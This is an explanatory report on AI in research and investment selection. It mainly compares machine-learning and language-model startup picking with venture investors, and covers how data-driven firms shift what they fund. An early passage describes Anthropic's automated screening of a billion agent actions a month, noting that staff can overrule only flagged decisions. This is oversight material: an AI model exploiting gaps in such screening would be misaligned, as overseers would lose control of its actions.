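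"Led" is a level on a scale that the research institute Epoch AI developed, and it falls between collaborating with people and working fully autonomously. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story on KSL, reports that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. The 26% figure measures who does the work, so it doesn't mean that Claude chose 26% of Anthropic's research projects or controlled 26% of its budget.

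Other evidence suggests that people still choose most of the questions. Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) considers a future in which people spend most of their time on the small share of work that sets the direction, while Claude does the rest. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) notes that the report names choosing goals as something Claude still does less well.

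Outside evaluators broadly agree. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data. According to a summary by Globaïa, it found that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

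The line between choosing a question and working on it is not very sharp, though. Suppose a researcher asks Claude to find out why a model makes mistakes in long calculations. Claude runs a test, sees two possible causes and pursues one. After thirty such choices, the project may have taken a direction the researcher never considered. Anthropic has tested this kind of choice at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's next step matched or beat the human researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

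An AI agent that starts an experiment also uses computing power, which is scarce at an AI company. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. It's more likely that people gave Claude more safety work than that Claude prefers it, but Anthropic's figures aren't enough to tell. The answer matters a great deal for judging whether people or AI systems are steering the research.

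### Who sets the goal, and who can overrule the model

| Case | Who sets the goal | What the model does | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "la Caixa" | The foundation, partly through its past awards | Suggests rejections | Two human checkers |
| Neotec | CDTI, through its criteria and survey | Scores social impact, in a test only | Each assessor |
| Stanford Impact Labs | The organisation | Ranks proposals | Staff and reviewers |
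| Humanities grants | DOGE | Labels grants and supplies reasons | DOGE, but in practice not the agency's head |
| Sanofi | Company management | Recommends advancing or halting drugs | The committee |
| Anthropic | Mostly research staff | Carries out research and chooses many of the steps | Staff, and automatic checks |

People set the main goal in all six cases, but they don't always state it outright. DOGE typed its goal into a prompt. "la Caixa" conveyed much of its goal through examples of what it had funded before. Because that part of the goal isn't written down, its staff may not know exactly what the model rewards, and the goal is harder to correct.

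The right to overrule a model is also less useful to someone who doesn't know a model was involved. McDonald could see that some of the reasons made no sense, but he didn't know where they came from, and DOGE ignored his objections anyway. The power he lost went to two other officials, not to ChatGPT.

At Anthropic, the difficulty is the number of decisions. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and the company says it screens every action before an agent carries it out. It screened more than a billion actions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. People can't review a billion actions a month, so software must do nearly all of the screening, and staff can overrule only the decisions it flags or that they happen to check themselves.

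## Do algorithms pick better startups than people do?

Most of the evidence on whether algorithms pick better startups than people do comes from back-tests, which test a selection rule on past cases whose outcomes are already known. A researcher might train a model on companies founded up to 2013, have it choose among companies founded later, and compare its choices with those of investors. Models choose better than investors in most published back-tests, but it's much less certain that they would do so with real money.

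### Investments that looked bad at the time

Diag Davenport, then a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, studied 16,054 startups that had gone through one of the top 100 accelerators and incubators, programmes that support new companies, between 2009 and 2016. The model used their finances at the time, their founders' backgrounds and how they made money, according to Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022). Davenport trained it on data from 2009–2013 and tested it on 2014–2016, as LeCompte explains in *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*

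About half of the investments were predictably bad, according to the paper's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Are some VC investments predictably bad?* "Predictably bad" means that the model predicted a lower return than investors could easily have got elsewhere, for instance from an index fund, not that the investment was certain to fail. Moving the money from weak startups into shares or bonds would have earned investors another $900 million on $9 billion, or 10% (1,000 basis points). One press account misprints this as 100 basis points.

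Institutional Investor's *Venture Capitalists Are Making Predictably Bad Investments* reports that the data came from PitchBook, a commercial database. PitchBook shows what is known about a company now, which may be more than an investor could see in 2014. For example, if someone later added a founder's new board seat to the record, the model may have learned from it.

French government records largely avoid this problem. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, used surveys that founders answered soon after registering their companies, and matched 121,936 companies to later tax records. They trained a model on companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006 to predict revenue five years later from facts such as the founder's age, education and hiring plans. Then they tested it on 37,353 companies founded in 2010, about 120 of which had venture capital.

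The 120 companies that the model ranked highest had more revenue on average than the 120 that investors had backed, and fewer of them failed. The investors did show some skill, since the model rated the typical company they backed as more likely to be sold or listed on a stock market than 83% of all the companies.

But investors favoured men, graduates of elite schools and founders based in Paris more than their higher success rates justified. Lyonnet and Stern estimate that men were 1.4 times as likely to get funding as their predicted success would justify, founders in Paris twice as likely, and graduates of elite schools three times as likely. They suggest that investors look for people who resemble the most successful founders. Davenport also found that American investors relied too much on founders' backgrounds.

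In *Discussion of “Machine Learning about Venture Capital Choices”*, the economist Ramana Nanda (2025) doubts that the French model selected for the same thing as the investors. Its main version predicts the logarithm of revenue, so growing from €10,000 to €100,000 counts as much as growing from €10 million to €100 million. A model can therefore score well by finding solid small businesses, while venture investors are looking for the rare enormous one.

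Lyonnet and Stern also trained the model to predict company sales and stock market listings, which are how investors get paid. Its picks produced the same number of these as the investors' picks did. This may understate the model's ability, because venture investors help their companies reach a sale or listing, but the result is still much weaker than the one for revenue.

Another approach is to give people and a model the same task. Retterath's *Human Versus Computer* showed 111 investment professionals one-page summaries of ten companies and asked each to choose the five most promising. A model trained on 77,279 European companies beat the median professional by 25% and the average by 29%. But with only five picks, a 25% gap could mean five correct picks instead of four. Retterath, who wanted to build trust in machine screening, recommends that a model narrow the pool and people make the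 final choice.

Bissoto (2024), in *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, tested models on 34,902 American funding rounds from Crunchbase, a startup database, and counted an eventual stock market listing as success. In the best-known result, a model put 55% more money into successful startups than a simulated average investor who picks at random, and about half as much into failures. This shows that success is partly predictable, but it does not show that the model beats skilled investors. Even a model that saw only features of a startup's name raised its success rate in one late funding stage from 18% to 26%, perhaps because names follow industry fashions.

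Around 2015–2016, predictability for the first large funding round stopped rising and declined slightly. Bissoto attributes this to investors having begun to use the same methods and compete for the same companies. Google, Meta and Microsoft released free machine-learning software at about that time, and their presence in the funding rounds of startups that later went public rose from 1.2% to about 6.25%. But the decline is small, and the newest companies may look harder to predict because they had had the least time to go public.

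### VCBench and the six-fold advantage

Accuracy figures from these studies are hard to compare because the studies define success differently. *DIALECTIC* (2026), a paper on a system for evaluating startups, lists earlier work with definitions ranging from five years' survival to a stock market listing. Accuracy is also easy to inflate when success is rare. If 9% of startups succeed, a model that rejects them all is right 91% of the time. An investor cares more about precision, the share of picks that succeed.

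*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) measured the precision of nine language models on 9,000 anonymised founder profiles covering each founder's education and career before starting the company. A founder counted as successful if the company sold or listed for more than $500 million, or raised more than that.

| Selector | Precision | Share of successes in the pool | Precision relative to the pool |
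|---|---|---|---|
| The market as a whole | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1 |
| Y Combinator, a startup accelerator | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| Top venture firms | 5.6% | 1.9% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 9% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 9% | 6.6 |

The base rate, the share of all candidates that succeed, is 1.9% in the real market. The benchmark uses 9%, because a test with very few successes gives unstable results. Comparing DeepSeek-V3's 59.1% directly with Y Combinator's 3.2% would therefore be unfair. Chen and colleagues scale the human figures to match the benchmark by multiplying them by 9 and dividing by 1.9, which turns the top firms' 5.6% into about 26.5%. The last column of the table makes the same comparison more simply.

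Picking 100 startups at the market's rate would yield about 2 successes. Y Combinator would get about 3 and the top firms 5 or 6. A selector with six times the market's precision would get about 11.

Chen and colleagues warn that precision does not scale linearly with the base rate. Their results for the separate parts of the test imply that DeepSeek-V3 picked 42 founders, of whom 24 were among the 810 successes and 18 among the 8,190 failures. With the same error rates in a pool of 100,000 startups with the market's base rate, it would pick about 56 of the 1,900 successes and 216 of the 98,100 failures. Its precision would be about 21%, or eleven times the base rate, so the simple conversion may understate the model's advantage.

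There are stronger reasons to doubt the six-fold figure. It depends on only 42 picks by DeepSeek-V3, which picked nobody in one of the six parts of the test and missed 97% of the successful founders. The benchmark also seems easier than the real market. It counts a company that sold for $50 million as neither a success nor a failure, so the models never had to tell such middling companies from the great ones. GPT-4o did best on a score that combines precision with the share of successes found, and its advantage over the top firms was small.

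One of the authors, Yigit Ihlamur, co-founded Vela Partners, a venture firm with $25 million under management in 2023, according to Vela Partners' *World's First Product-Led and AI-Powered VC Firm Comes Out of Stealth* (2023). Vela markets itself as AI-powered, so it benefits if AI looks better than the top venture firms. To their credit, the authors published a long list of caveats and released half of the data for others to test.

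Newer systems have done better. GPT-4o's combined score was 25.1%, and by April 2026 a system from Vela's own research group had reached 36.6%. *Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM* (2026) reports that language models still dominated the leaderboard in May, though at considerable cost.

But a very simple rule also does well. In *When Career Data Runs Out*, Yagiz Ihlamur (2026) tested picking every founder who had previously sold a company or taken one public. In the training data, 24.5% of these founders succeeded, which is 2.7 times the base rate and close to the top firms' 2.9. A model using 28 facts about each founder reached 3.6 times the base rate on new data. Ihlamur works at Amazon but is not fully independent of Vela, having worked with it on another benchmark.

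The rule misses the roughly 84% of successful founders who had no such record, and their careers looked almost the same as those of founders who failed. Much of what these models detect is therefore something any investor would look up. Better models probably won't help much unless they also use information on the product, the market and the rest of the team.

### Eleven modest successes or two enormous ones

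Counting successes doesn't measure how large they are. An investor who owns 5% of eleven companies receives $330 million if each sells for $600 million. Another investor who owns 5% of two successful companies receives about $2 billion if one sells for $600 million and the other for $40 billion. VCBench would still score the first investor's picks more than five times as high.

Profits in venture capital are very uneven. Jackson and Strebulaev found that fewer than 40% of venture capitalists with any investments ever get credit for a successful one, so a typical investor may have no successes. A model that favours founders with proven careers might find many good companies and still miss the strange one that becomes enormous. The economist Maxime Bonelli found that investors who use data systems avoid more failures but also back fewer of the greatest successes.

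Some apparent mistakes may also be deliberate. Nanda notes that venture capitalists' pay can lead them to prefer a 1% chance of a billion dollars to a guaranteed ten million, though the two are worth the same on average. A first investment also lets them put in more money if the company does well and walk away if it doesn't. That option is worth most when the outcome is very uncertain. A model trained to avoid failures would treat many such bets as errors.

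A model can instead be trained to predict large successes. Bissoto trained one to predict which startups would later raise far more money than they had so far. At the earliest stage, 55% of the model's picks did, compared with 41% of the simulated investor's. Later fundraising is only a rough guide to profit, but the result suggests that models aren't limited to picking safe companies.

### Companies that nobody funded

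Suppose every investor turns down the three engineers with the battery design, and their company closes a year later. The design may have been poor, or the company may have run out of money. Nobody knows what the company would have been worth with funding, so a back-test can't fairly score a model that would have backed it.

Davenport's test mostly avoids this problem because it only moves money out of startups and into shares or bonds, whose returns are known. VCBench and Bissoto's data cover companies that somebody funded. None of these tests can show whether a model would find good companies that every investor had rejected.

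Lyonnet and Stern can compare companies with and without venture capital, because tax records show revenue for both. They argue that if a company did better without venture capital than others did with it, venture capital would probably not have hurt it enough to reverse the result. They estimate that dropping the half of backed companies with the lowest predicted performance would have raised investors' average return multiple by 40%. Investing only in the top 1% of all companies by predicted performance would have raised it by nearly 200%. They estimated these returns from revenue, because companies without investors had no investment returns to measure.

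Most of the possible gain therefore comes from companies that investors never backed, where the evidence is weakest. Nanda objects that nobody knows which of these companies wanted venture capital. A founder with a profitable business and a bank loan, for example, may not want to sell a fifth of the company.

The reply from Lyonnet and Stern is fairly good. They looked at promising companies that resembled venture-backed ones in industry, growth plans and financial difficulties. More than half had bank loans, but the founders named getting outside funding as their main obstacle. When they restricted the model to industries and places where investors were already active, the estimated gain fell to 50%, which is still large.

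### Knowing how things turned out

A model can also do well in a back-test because its data includes information from after the date of the prediction, a problem called look-ahead bias. *CrunchLLM* (Sadia and Cheng, 2025) reports more than 80% accuracy at predicting which companies had been sold or listed. But the model's inputs included the total money each company had raised and its number of executives, both from a copy of Crunchbase made in June 2025. For a company that listed in 2015, those figures may include money raised and executives hired after the listing.

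Vela's *PHBench* (2026) has a milder version of the same problem. It uses a startup's launch on the website Product Hunt to predict whether the startup will raise its first large funding round. One of its developers acknowledges in a comment on Product Hunt's *Leading quant VC* that the team collected the founders' follower counts in 2026. For older launches, those counts include followers gained after the funding.

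Language models are harder to evaluate, because they may have read about the companies they are judging. Chen and colleagues tested whether models could recognise 300 successful founders from their profiles. When the researchers hid little more than the founders' names, a Google model with web search identified 77% of them. When they also removed company names, universities, places and exact dates, it identified 15%, and a model without web search identified about 1%. Of the founders GPT-4o picked as successes, 46% were successful when it saw the fuller profiles and 29% when it saw the anonymised ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that most of this drop occurred because GPT-4o could no longer recognise the founders, though some of it may reflect the loss of useful facts.

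Anonymising founders deals with this objection fairly well, but it can't remove all of the model's hindsight. The profiles still give the industry, and the training data of a model trained in 2024 includes information about which industries did well in the 2010s, which an investor in 2012 could only guess.

The problem is more serious in *Predicting Startup Success Using Large Language Models* (2026), where Maarouf, Bakiaj and Feuerriegel hid only the companies' names. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash a startup's description from the end of 2015 and basic facts about the company. They also gave it the 25 most similar successes and the 25 most similar failures among other startups, and asked for a one-word prediction. Success meant a sale, a stock market listing or any further funding by 2020. About 35% of the 4,034 startups in the data succeeded.

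The model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 71.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. Without any examples it was 65.2%. Conventional statistical models got about 63%, but the researchers trained them on the same 50 examples, far fewer than such models normally need. The method chooses similar startups as its examples, but this helped only slightly, since 50 examples picked at random gave 70.2%. The method is promising for a small firm with few past deals. It is unclear how much of its success comes from analogy and how much from memory, since a company's description of its own product can be nearly as recognisable as its name.

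### Getting into the deal

A back-test assumes that an investor can buy a share of any company the model picks, at the price someone else paid. That assumption is least realistic for the founders VCBench models find most easily. Someone who has already sold a company will probably have several offers, and may well choose a famous firm over an unknown one with a good algorithm. Chen and colleagues concede that competition and reputation limit which deals investors can get, and that their comparison does not account for this.

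The objection is weaker for overlooked founders. The companies that Lyonnet and Stern's model favoured tended to lack the usual marks of success, so their founders would probably have had few other offers. The researchers also calculated that the price would cancel the gain only if it gave investors worse terms than those in about 92% of early French venture deals.

Investors also help their companies hire, find customers and raise more money. Part of the top firms' 5.6% success rate comes from this help and from their reputation, so it overstates how well they choose. But investors' help also raises a model's success rate in a back-test, because the startups it picks had investors too. A fund that replaced those investors with software would need someone else to help its companies, or would have to join deals that another investor leads, as Correlation Ventures does.

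### Forecasts made in advance

In a live trial, people and models make predictions before anyone knows the outcome, so hindsight can't affect them. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) reports one on Kickstarter, a website where people pay towards new products before they exist. The researchers asked which of 30 American technology projects, all still raising money, would raise the most. Working from anonymised summaries of about 500 words, 19 language models compared every pair of projects and 346 managers compared a few pairs each. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30. The researchers registered the forecasts before the results came in.

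Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put 79% of the pairs in the right order. The best of the three investors got 67% right, the managers as a group 56%, and another investor 52%, barely better than guessing. On a scale where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one, the best model scored 0.74 and the best investor 0.45. That difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063), but it is probably real, because all 19 models averaged about 0.51, which is higher than the best person's score.

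The trial also shows that a good overall ranking can matter little. The managers scored only 0.19 on the same scale, yet their top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. One project raised about $482,000, while the average was $44,000, so anyone who left it out missed about 40% of the available total.

These results are good evidence that language models can judge what strangers will pay for, but weaker evidence about venture capital. The investors had professional experience but were students or recent graduates, and nobody could meet the founders or ask them questions. A Kickstarter campaign ends within weeks, long before anyone knows whether the company behind it will last.

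In an older study, David McKenzie and Dario Sansone followed firms that had entered a national business-plan competition in Nigeria. The judges' scores had no relation to the firms' survival, sales or profits three years later. Models that the researchers fitted afterwards, using facts such as the founder's age and the type of business, did a little better, but machine learning did not noticeably improve on simpler statistics. Every method predicted poorly. The study came out before language models could read a business plan, and most of the firms were not the kind that venture investors look for.

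Venture-backed startups take seven to ten years to produce real outcomes, so quick trials need a substitute measure of success. In *YC Bench*, Benhenda (2026) tried to identify the strongest of 196 startups in one Y Combinator batch by counting how often Google results mentioned them before the application deadline. This method found 14 of the top 20. But for most of the startups, the score that decided the top 20 was a later count of Google mentions, so the test largely measured whether early publicity predicted later publicity. More usefully, the method found six of the 11 startups that had published figures for things like revenue or users, when chance would have found about one.

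AI now does very well in general forecasting contests. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) reports a separate comparison on questions from May to August, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in spring 2025.

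Some of this skill should carry over to startups. Good forecasters in any field start from base rates and avoid overweighting vivid details, such as a founder's elite degree. But contest questions usually have answers within months, and forecasters can often find plenty of public information about them. They can find little about a new company, and they may wait a decade to learn from a mistake.

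Contests also reward accurate probabilities, while an investor mainly needs to tell better startups from worse ones. Someone who gave every startup a 2% chance of great success would be about right on average but wouldn't help an investor choose between them. The Metaculus results are therefore most relevant to questions that are answered early, such as whether a startup will raise its next round within a year. They give much less reason to trust a model's prediction of which three-person company will be worth billions in 2036.

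## Do investors who use algorithms back different technologies?

A back-test shows what a model would have chosen, but investors don't have to follow their models, and the direction of technology depends on where their money actually goes. A few researchers have therefore studied how venture firms' investments changed after the firms adopted data systems. The most important of these studies, Bonelli's *Data-driven Investors* (2023, last revised February 2025), concludes that the firms moved toward familiar kinds of business and missed more of the rare, major successes. A newer study by Melissa Crumling, a finance researcher, seems at first to contradict it.

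### More of what investors have funded before

Venture firms rarely announce when they start using an algorithm, so Bonelli inferred it from jobs, since a firm that employs people to build data systems probably uses such systems. Dozens of firms had built software that automatically tracks startups and scores their prospects, Bonelli explains in *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs*, an interview with HEC Paris, the business school where Bonelli did the research as a doctoral student. Inferring adoption from jobs misses firms that just buy rankings from a data supplier, and it can't show how closely partners follow the scores.

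Bonelli also measured how familiar each startup's business was by comparing the text of its business description with the descriptions of startups in the same industry that venture investors had funded earlier. The closer the match, the higher the startup's backward similarity. A common way to compare two texts is to count the words in each, give unusual words more weight, and calculate how much the two lists overlap. An app for restaurant bookings would score high, because investors have funded many companies with nearly the same description. The first company to store electricity by lifting concrete blocks would have scored low.

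This measures the wording of company descriptions, so it can misjudge the technology itself. If the three engineers with the battery design describe their company as making longer-lasting batteries for electric cars, it will look familiar even if the chemistry is new. A pointless business will look novel if nobody has tried it before. These errors matter less in an average over many investments, where they are more likely to hide a real difference than to create a false one.

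After adopting data systems, firms put a larger share of their investments into startups with high backward similarity. They also chose better among these startups, more of which survived and raised further money. They did not get better at choosing novel startups, and they became less likely to fund companies that later went public or obtained highly cited patents. The patent result suggests that the firms were missing new technology as well as large profits. Neither the abstract nor the interview gives the size of these effects.

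*Data-Driven Venture Capital (DDVC)* (2021), an earlier study, seems more favourable to algorithms. It compared matched portfolios of startups from data-driven and other firms, and found that adopting a data-driven strategy tends to lead to more successful exits, which usually means sales and stock market listings. This could be consistent with Bonelli, because a firm can have more exits in total but fewer enormous ones. Sales are much more common than listings, and many of them are modest.

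### Why prediction favours the familiar

Bonelli argues that the tilt arises because data systems are good at forecasting outcomes that occur often in past data. Suppose a model's records include 400 food-delivery startups, of which 60 succeeded. The true success rate for such companies is then probably between 12% and 19%, and there are enough cases to compare experienced founders with beginners, or large cities with small ones. If the records include only five companies that store electricity in concrete blocks, and one succeeded, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 70%, and there are too few cases to make similar comparisons.

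A model can shift money away from novel startups even if it doesn't score them lower on average. Suppose there are 500 familiar startups and 500 novel ones, with an average chance of success of 10% in both groups. The model can distinguish strong familiar startups from weak ones, so its estimates for them range from 1% to 40%. It has little information about the novel ones, so it estimates about 10% for all of them. An investor who takes the fifty highest scores will pick only familiar startups, although the two groups are equally good on average.

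Major successes are also hard to predict because they are rare. If one startup in 500 becomes enormous, a database of 10,000 startups contains about twenty examples, and these may have little in common. This gives model builders another reason to measure success by later fundraising, which would fit Bonelli's finding that adopters got better at picking companies that survive and raise more money.

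### A fund of 100 investments

An invented example shows what the tilt could do to a fund. The fund makes 100 investments of $1 million each, half in familiar startups and half in novel ones. A familiar startup has a 30% chance of returning three times the investment, and better screening raises that chance to 40%. A novel startup has a 2% chance of returning 60 times the investment, and better screening doesn't change that. The rest return nothing.

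| Fund | Familiar | Novel | Expected return, as a multiple | Expected rare successes | Typical return if no novel startup succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without screening | 50 | 50 | 1.05 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| With screening, same mix | 50 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| With screening, fewer novel startups | 80 | 20 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.96 |

A fund that adopts screening and moves from 50 novel startups to 20 raises its expected return from 1.05 to 1.2 times its money, while its expected number of rare successes falls from 1.0 to 0.4. All of the gain comes from better screening. A screened familiar startup has a 40% chance of returning 3 times the money and a novel one has a 2% chance of returning 60 times, so both return 1.2 times on average, and any mix of the two would have given the fund the same expected return. Its partners might easily credit the gain to dropping the novel startups instead.

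The shift does reduce a fund's loss when none of its novel startups succeeds. A fund with 50 novel startups has a 36% chance of this outcome. It then typically gets back $60 million of its $100 million, and its partners may struggle to raise another fund. With 20 novel startups, the chance rises to 67%, but the fund then typically gets back $96 million. Partners who worry about their next fund have good reason to prefer the shift, even though it produces fewer than half as many rare successes.

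If screening raised the success rate of familiar startups to 45%, they would return 1.35 times the money invested on average, and dropping the novel ones would increase the fund's profits too. The loss would then fall mainly on others who might have benefited from the new technologies. A firm could avoid this loss by reserving part of its money for novel startups, but its returns would be somewhat lower.

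### What Amazon's cloud launch can show

A firm may change its strategy first and hire data scientists afterwards. If its partners decide to concentrate on familiar software businesses, they may want an algorithm to find more of them, and the change in strategy would then have caused the firm to adopt the algorithm. To test whether algorithms change what firms invest in, Bonelli needed something that pushed some firms toward algorithms for reasons unrelated to the kinds of startups they preferred.

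Bonelli used the 2006 launch of Amazon Web Services, which let companies rent computing power and storage instead of buying their own machines. Renting made software and web businesses much cheaper to start, so more people started them. Investors in those industries suddenly had many more companies to assess and a stronger reason to automate their screening. Amazon had first developed the services for its own operations, and Ewens and colleagues note that neither founders nor investors anticipated when they would launch. If the investors most exposed to the launch later adopted more algorithms and also moved toward familiar businesses, the algorithms could be the reason.

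This works only if the launch affected those investors' choices through screening alone. Ewens and colleagues show that it also changed venture investing directly. In the affected industries, startups' first funding rounds shrank by about 20%, and venture firms made nearly twice as many first investments per year. Investors joined fewer boards, gave up on more companies after the first round and backed younger, less experienced founders. Practitioners call this approach "spray and pray". It would have made sense without any algorithm, because trying an idea and dropping it had become cheap.

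The cloud launch's direct effects are unlikely to explain Bonelli's finding that investors who adopted data systems got better at avoiding failures, because startups in the affected industries became more likely to fail. They could explain the tilt toward familiar businesses, though. A rush of new companies into the same few industries probably produces many similar startups, so anyone investing there would end up with more of them.

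The result on major successes is also open to doubt. Ewens and colleagues conclude that many of the extra investments were long shots, less likely to succeed but worth more if they did. Adding many long shots to a portfolio lowers the share of its companies that become major successes, even if the number that do stays the same. Comparing investors who fund the same industry in the same year would remove some of these problems, since they choose from the same pool of startups. But the change in how the most exposed investors worked would still affect the comparison.

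Venture capital was also changing in other ways. Carniel, Gastaud and Dalle (2019), in *The temporal evolution of venture investment strategies in sector space*, analysed 110,000 American funding rounds from 2000 to 2017. Over about a decade, early-stage investment moved toward lower-tech sectors and became much more concentrated, while accelerators emerged as a new kind of investor. The shift toward ideas that investors could test cheaply, which Ewens and colleagues documented, also drew investment away from complex technologies. At least part of the move away from complex technologies therefore probably had causes other than algorithms.

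Bonelli's conclusion is still plausible. An algorithm that works best on familiar startups should improve an investor's choices among them and draw money toward them, and Bonelli found both patterns. The cloud launch is weaker evidence than it first appears, and it leaves the size of the effect particularly uncertain.

### New places, familiar businesses

In *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists*, Crumling (2024) asked whether data systems lead investors to startups outside their usual circles. Crumling followed 927 American venture firms from 2010 to 2022 and counted a firm as data-driven from the date it hired its first data scientist, or someone in a similar job, to help find and screen startups. Only 59 firms qualified, including some of the largest, such as Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. These 59 firms made about 22 investments a year on average,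 compared with eight at other firms. Because the two groups are so different, Crumling's main results compare each firm with itself before and after the hire.

After the hire, firms made about 15% more investments a year outside the main venture centres (the San Francisco Bay Area, New York and Boston), which is only about half an extra investment a year per firm. In places with very little earlier venture activity, the increase was about 60%, or only one extra investment per firm every six or seven years. Firms that specialised in one industry also became about 40% more likely to invest in a different one.

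Firms often hire data scientists when they are growing, so they might have spread to new places anyway. Crumling checked this by matching the data-driven firms with similar firms that had hired a venture partner, who also helps to find deals. The firms with a new venture partner also made 11% to 17% more investments, but the extra ones were in the main centres. This is fairly good evidence that growth alone doesn't explain the move to new places.

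Crumling has since revised the study and summarised the new results for ECGI, a corporate governance institute. Data-driven firms made about 20% more investments outside their usual regions and industries, though their total number of investments grew no faster than that of other expanding firms. They were especially likely to fund first-time founders and people who hadn't attended elite universities. Lyonnet and Stern found that investors give too much weight to elite degrees, so data systems may be correcting that mistake.

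These results fit with Bonelli's because the two studies measure different things. For example, a first-time founder in Tulsa who makes booking software for dentists is an outsider to a San Francisco investor who has never funded anything in Oklahoma. But the business has high backward similarity because it closely resembles dozens that investors have already funded. A Stanford professor with an untried design for a fusion reactor might be in the same investor's network, yet have a novel business. If the investor funds the Tulsa founder instead of the professor, money reaches a wider range of people but supports a narrower range of technologies.

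Even Crumling's finding on industries is compatible with investors favoring familiar technologies. When a software investor first backs a medical device company, the industry is new to the investor, but the company may be quite ordinary for that industry. Backward similarity measures how closely a startup resembles its industry's past, not the investor's. A researcher could test this explanation directly by calculating backward similarity for the investments that Crumling counts as outside a firm's network.

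The way data systems find startups probably contributes to both effects. As Crumling explains, these systems can identify any startup with a digital presence. The booking software company has customers, a website and job advertisements wherever its founder lives. A laboratory team with a new material may produce few such signs for years, even if it works a mile from the investor's office.

Better information seems to have widened access to bank loans too, by making distance matter less. In *Looking at venture capitalists in the rearview mirror*, the economist Mazet Sonilhac describes research on French banks that gained high-speed internet between 1999 and 2007. The banks began lending to small businesses farther away, and the quality of their loans did not fall.

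Bonelli's and Crumling's findings on major successes are harder to reconcile. In Crumling's 2024 version, data-driven firms' investments outside the main centres were more likely to fail than their investments inside them, but also more likely to list on a stock market or reach a valuation of $1 billion. In the newer version, out-of-network investments that survived the early funding rounds were more likely to become major successes. Counting only survivors makes this result look stronger than it is. If weak companies outside the network close sooner, the survivors will be an unusually good group, even if the investor chose no better at the start.

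Both studies could be right, because Bonelli's covers all of a firm's investments and Crumling's result concerns a minority of them. For example, a firm that found one more great company in Tulsa but missed two in Palo Alto could be consistent with both results. Crumling's evidence counts against the stronger claim that data systems can't find major successes at all. These systems may find them when the type of business is familiar and only the founder or the place is unusual.

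### Do language models have the same tilt?

Bonelli studied systems that look for statistical patterns in records of past startups. A language model doesn't need such records, and one trained on a lot of chemistry might recognise a good battery design that is unlike anything investors have funded. But its training text also describes the past, including which kinds of company people admired. Nobody seems to have repeated Bonelli's comparison for venture firms that adopted language models, and most investments made since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are too recent to have produced major successes.

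Such a study would also have the same problem as the one with Amazon's cloud. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* that the release of ChatGPT changed startups. The most exposed ones cut jobs, became more productive and moved through funding rounds faster. Venture investors shifted toward smaller, more frequent investments. If their choices also became more or less novel at that time, it would be hard to tell whether this was because they used language models to choose or because the set of startups had changed.

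The closest available evidence comes from tests of whether language models can recognise novel research ideas. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) used 1,381 ideas that experts had rated from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). The models' ratings were off by about one point on average. They gave mostly 3s and 4s and almost never correctly identified the most and least novel ideas, although Gemini 3 Pro occasionally gave a 1 or a 5. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) also found that models avoid calling an idea "not novel" and look for some novelty even where there is none.

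These models don't seem to mark proposals down for novelty, and may score novelty too generously. But a funder can still end up with familiar projects, because if nearly every proposal gets a 3 or a 4 for novelty, the ranking will depend on criteria where the scores vary more, such as the team's record or the detail of the plan. A truly new idea then gains little from its novelty, much as novel startups with identical scores never reached the top of the list in the earlier example.

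The results also vary a lot between systems. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI reviewers of research papers. One called the work novel in 83% of its claims about novelty and another in only 41%, compared with 62% for human reviewers. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested six models and found that small changes to the prompt caused large swings in their accuracy. A funder could therefore, perhaps without noticing, make its choices more or less adventurous by changing the model or rewording the prompt.

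Some research does find a bias against new work. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which AI reviewers put technical soundness ahead of novelty and may have penalised innovative papers. But people don't reliably reward novelty either. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a 2016 experiment that randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals and found that their scores varied systematically with the proposals' novelty. It describes difficulty recognising exploratory work as a problem shared by human and automated reviewers. None of these tests involved startups or real investments, so they can't show that language models will repeat the tilt Bonelli found, but they give little reason to expect that the models will remove it.

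### Who backs the startups that adopters leave?

If one firm stops funding fusion reactors and another takes its place, the direction of technology hardly changes. Some replacement is likely, because when data-driven firms lose interest in novel startups, the remaining investors face less competition and can buy shares more cheaply.

Data-driven investments were also a small part of the market during the years Crumling studied, at 2,964 of 62,020, or just under 5%. Their share of the money was higher because data-driven firms are large. If all of these firms had cut novel startups from 50% of their investments to 20%, as in the example of the 100 investments, about 890 investments would have moved, or 1.4% of the total. Other investors could probably have replaced most of them. That would be much harder if most venture firms used similar systems, since few would be left to fund the novel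 startups that the others passed over.

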